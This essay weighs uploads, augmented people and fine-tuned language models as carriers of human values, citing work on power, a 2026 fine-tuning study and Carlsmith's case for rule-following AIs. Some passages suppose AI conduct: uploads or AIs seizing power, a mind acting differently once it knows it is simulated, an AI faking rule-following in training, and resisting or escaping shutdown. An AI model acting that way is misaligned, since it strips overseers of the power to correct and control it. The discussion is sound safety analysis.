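Wei Dai fears what people might do with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. He told Wyeth that uploading carefully chosen people would be "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier" than his own plan to pause AI development until philosophers understand how to make progress in philosophy. His concern was that power might corrupt the uploads, or that careful reflection might lead to selfish values. The second possibility would be worse, because choosing thoughtful people would not help.

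Psychologists have tested the first worry on a very small scale. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment for *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured *moral identity*, which is how important being a good person is to someone's sense of self. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, since power made the first group less likely to notice that a choice had a moral side and the second group more likely to.

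Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reached a gloomier result in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much money to give themselves and their followers. A leader could choose an option that raised her own pay while reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 participants, honest leaders behaved better at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

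The two studies suggest different policies. Choosing the right people to upload would solve much of the problem if power mostly brings out the character they already have, but would only delay it if power gradually corrupts honest people too. Neither study comes close to the situation Wei Dai worries about. The most powerful leaders in Bendahan's experiment had three followers, the game lasted less than a day, and the law still applied to everyone afterwards.

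History offers examples of people with far more power. Dearnaley thinks very few autocrats have served their citizens well, but notes that they may be a biased sample. Most dictators fought for their position, so they were unusual to begin with. Hereditary monarchs are a better sample because they got power by birth. Historians could estimate how much unchecked power changes an ordinary person by comparing kings who had similar upbringings but faced stronger or weaker parliaments. However, even an absolute king depended on soldiers and tax collectors who could desert him.

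An owner of uploads might not depend on anyone. Another of Wyeth's readers feared that people would run emulations on private servers and secretly do whatever they liked to them. These emulations couldn't overthrow a government that treated them badly, as citizens sometimes can, so the reader expected governments to neglect their rights over time. Wyeth thought this too speculative and hoped that the first uploads would shape the laws well. Elsewhere he conceded that the record isn't encouraging, since countries that forbid cruelty to animals also allow factory farming.

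### Whether uploads would be aligned with each other

Dearnaley argues that a human mind is not a safe template. He thinks people who call uploads aligned because they have human values confuse having human desires, which Stalin also had, with caring about other people's desires. If people were reliably aligned with each other, they would never have needed locks or police. A truly aligned mind would want only to help, and he thinks even the best parents are not that selfless.

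He therefore thinks that people would have to solve alignment before they could safely upload anyone, and that supporters of uploading have this order backwards. An upload far more intelligent than its neighbours could persuade, cheat or dominate them, and torture and thought control would be easier in a virtual world than in this one. The only workable protection he can see is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload.

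Wyeth answered a similar objection by saying that he would upload more than ten people at first and perhaps everyone eventually. If a few turned out to be dangerous, the rest would band together and enforce rules, as people do now. Suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of being someone who would seize power if they could. The chance of at least one such person is 40% among ten uploads and over 99% among a hundred. But the chance that such people form a majority of the ten is about three in a million.

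The argument depends on whether a dangerous minority can get far ahead of the rest. If every upload runs at the same speed and none can alter itself, one villain faces nine opponents of about equal ability, and Wyeth is probably right. But if one can secretly make itself ten times as intelligent, the other nine may be unable to stop it. The assumption that the uploads go bad independently also fails if power corrupts, because power would then affect all ten at once.

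Choosing the ten would also be a political problem. Wei Dai pointed out that people who are good at philosophy are much more likely to be atheists, so a group picked for that skill wouldn't represent humanity, and many people would oppose it. Wyeth said that if he were among the first uploads, he would probably add many rationalists, the community he belongs to, in the second batch, which is unlikely to reassure people outside that community.

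Another solution, suggested by one reader of *3. Uploading*, is for researchers to experiment on an upload, with full access to its brain, and edit it until it is safe. He called this dystopian, since it means enslaving something close to a person, but said he would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. Wyeth's reason for trusting an upload is also that it keeps the whole of somebody's judgement, and nobody could be sure that it still did after heavy editing.

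### Augmented people

An augmented mind avoids several of these problems. Someone who takes a drug that sharpens her memory, or whose parents chose an embryo with a good chance of high intelligence, still has one body and ordinary friends, and nobody can copy her overnight. She thinks at roughly the speed of the people around her, so she gets feedback on her mistakes about as often as they do. If the method changes people's values for the worse, others may notice while it has affected only a few people, though a child born after embryo selection would take twenty years to show the change.

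Wei Dai wants people eventually to build an AI assistant that is extremely good at philosophy, to help them solve alignment. But he would have them wait at least several decades first, and probably until they had enhanced human intelligence. Wyeth said that a long pause with enhancement sounded great, but doubted that governments could maintain one as computing power gets cheaper. Wyeth also proposed something between augmentation and uploading. A person could run an emulation of herself for twenty seconds at a time, to warn her when she was about to take a reasoning step she would soon regret. She would stay in charge, and the emulation would have no time to drift or become lonely.

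The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that raising people's abilities without improving their morals would increase the danger of enormous harm. They point out that it is much easier to do harm than to do good on the same scale. A driver can kill several people in a few seconds, but few of us will ever get the chance to save several lives at once. As science advances, more people become able to do enormous harm, and it takes only one person who wants to do it. They conclude that people urgently need to find ways to improve moral character, by biological means if necessary.

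Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if she could, and only 1,000 people have the skill. The expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.001. If augmentation gives the skill to a million people, that number rises to 1, even though the augmented people are as moral as everyone else.

The calculation leaves out defence, since the same million people could also develop vaccines and better ways to detect new diseases. Whether they could do so fast enough depends on the weapon. The philosopher John Harris gave a different reply. He argued that people become more moral largely by reasoning better, so raising intelligence is itself a kind of moral improvement. The evidence on numeracy and political bias gives this little support within the normal human range, where more able people seem to be about as biased as everyone else.

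Moral enhancement also needs someone to decide what counts as an improvement. Making people more empathetic might lead them to favour victims they can picture over larger numbers they can't. Many governments would welcome an enhancement that made people more obedient. If an enhancement changes the values people use to judge it, their satisfaction afterwards isn't good evidence that it worked.

### Emulations kept in familiar surroundings

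In 2018, Wei Dai proposed using emulations as judges while keeping them away from power and novelty. A small group would live together in a safe, familiar virtual world, where no outsider could manipulate them and little would surprise them. They would reflect on their values, and a powerful AI would aim at whatever they eventually concluded.

Running such a group of emulations for long enough would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from ordinary people as a rough guide to what the emulations would say. If those people later became corrupted and the AI had become powerful enough, it could stop relying on them and work out the emulations' conclusions directly.

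An AI safety researcher objected that people who face a situation may judge it better than emulations who think about it from somewhere safe. Another researcher replied that the emulations could have any experience they wanted, including any they thought they needed to judge a situation well. The first researcher accepted this and said he had misunderstood the purpose of the safe surroundings, which was to let the emulations meet new experiences when they were ready, not to keep them from having any.

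His original worry had some merit, though. He mentioned that an emulation might choose not to be waterboarded, even if it needed that experience to decide properly on behalf of others. Hitchens volunteered, but beforehand he thought he understood waterboarding well enough to approve of it. The emulations would have to predict which experiences would change their minds, which is a form of generalising in advance. They would also have to distinguish experiences that inform them from ones that merely dull their reactions.

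Other participants in the discussion had raised two more problems. An emulation might work out that it was living in a simulation and behave differently as a result. It might also turn out to be selfish, and use its position to benefit itself at the expense of the people it was supposed to speak for. Safe surroundings would not prevent this selfishness, because it would have come from the original person.

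### Trained models as carriers of human values

Pressman thinks no one needs to copy a brain, because a machine that works nothing like one might learn to continue the pattern of human values, as language models already continue human writing. Older arguments about AI relied on the assumption that nobody could put a flexible picture of human values into a computer before it became too powerful to correct. He thinks language models have changed this and may have brought researchers closer to halfway than to 5% of the way to solving alignment.

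Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested how a language model extends a narrow set of opinions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, training it a little further on extra examples. One version was trained on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned right, and another on the same questions with answers that leaned left. They then asked both versions about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and holiday plans, and a separate model scored how far left or right each answer was.

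| Extra training | Examples | Average shift on other subjects (positive is left) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice that stressed structural causes | 50 | +0.15 |

Fifty answers about hiring and performance reviews moved the model's politics almost as far as 200 answers written to be left-wing. Harmless questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, produced hardly any shift. The pattern also appeared when the models chose between two answers, so the scoring model's own politics can't explain it.

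When asked open questions calling for opinions of various groups of people, the original model never gave an extreme answer. The model trained on right-leaning economics did so in 28% of samples, and one trained on answers from someone with conservative tastes in music did so in 51%. Part of this may be a general loss of restraint, since a simple move to the right wouldn't explain why the model trained on right-leaning economics also gave more extreme answers to questions that invited hard-left views. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.31 on those questions, against 0.11 for the original.

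Graham and colleagues also showed the original model a few of the training examples without training it on them. Its answers on other subjects moved in the same direction as they did after training, but usually much less. In their summary, they say that they don't know the mechanism, but that the models seem to take on particular personas rather than a pure ideology. A model trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover, for example, moved right on some subjects and left on the environment.

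Pressman sees the results as partly good news. The models inferred from opinions about tax what sort of person holds them and what else that person would probably say. They could do this only because they had already learned a lot about how human opinions go together.

Some of the connections between opinions that language models learn are accidents of history. In Macy's parallel worlds, the first few people to answer often determined which opinions ended up together. A language model is trained on text from only one world, in which liking country music happens to go with particular views about immigration. It will extend such accidental connections to new situations as readily as those that follow from somebody's principles. Macy's participants could disagree with their party, and many did, but a model that has taken on a persona may have no values of its own that would lead it to disagree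 with that persona.

The findings also bear on Wyeth's plan. He warns against making an upload by fine-tuning a large language model on records of a person, though some people are already trying something similar by giving a model a very long description of themselves. If 200 economic opinions are enough to give a model a whole political personality, a copy made from a woman's diaries might fill the gaps with whatever is typical of people like her. The copy, though most convincing to strangers, would be most likely to get her views wrong where she disagrees with her friends.

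This workshop paper mainly tested one model from 2025. A smaller model, Gemma 3, shifted less (−0.04 and +0.09). The shifts were also small on an existing set of public opinion questions. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data removed most of the rightward shift but only about half of the leftward one. Graham and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length before they answer. We also don't know what the same material would do to people. Researchers could find out by paying volunteers to study 200 one-sided answers about economics and then asking them about crime and music.

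### How human-like a safe mind has to be

All these proposals assume that a safe mind should be human or close to human. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, questioned this in a 2025 essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange, inhuman drives, that the world such an AI would most like is worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligent AI would be able to create that world.

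Carlsmith thinks the first step is plausible. He also grants that an AI that pursues slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can would probably ruin the world. But he says nobody needs to build one, because people could instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. He thinks such an AI could have rather alien motives and still be safe.

His argument depends on the difference between aiming at outcomes and ruling out actions. An AI with the goal of minimising the number of lies in the world might take over the world to do it. An AI that refuses to lie only checks whether each action would be a lie, and rejects it if so. That check is like classifying photographs. A program can reliably recognise cats in new pictures even though it processes them in an unhuman way and makes some odd mistakes. Asking it for the most catlike image possible is much more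 demanding, because the search selects for images that the program rates as more catlike than we would.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some strange cases. Two honest people also disagree about a few odd cases, and we don't conclude that one of them is about to betray everybody. The difference matters if it arises in situations the AI will really face and would lead the AI to do something catastrophic. He complains that people have argued in detail that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster, but nobody has done the same for slightly wrong rules like schmonesty.

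He lists several weaknesses in the approach. An AI with a long-term goal and a rule against lying may look for a way to seize power without lying. The rule may also have too little weight when a great deal is at stake, or so much weight that the AI becomes useless. An AI that only pretends to follow rules during training would pass every test. He thinks relying on minds cleverer than ours with strange motives would be extremely dangerous. He says people should do it only briefly, with AIs of intermediate ability, while they look for something better. His hope rests partly on how well chatbots were following instructions in 2025, and success with those systems doesn't guarantee that more capable ones will follow instructions too.

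Carlsmith's distinction also applies to uploads. An upload that ruled the world would need almost exactly the right goals, and being human doesn't guarantee it would have them. He points out that the usual arguments about the danger of slightly wrong goals apply to differences between people, and even between the same person at different times, though AIs probably differ from us far more than we differ from each other.

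If the upload is supposed to follow instructions instead, being human may be a disadvantage. It would understand honesty and harm much as we do, so it would be easier to predict than an alien mind. But people generally resist being killed or having their values altered, and if a system goes wrong, its operators need to be able to shut it down or change its values. Wyeth suggests that uploads, which might otherwise live forever, would behave partly because their operators could punish them with shutdown. That threat would also give them a strong reason to escape.
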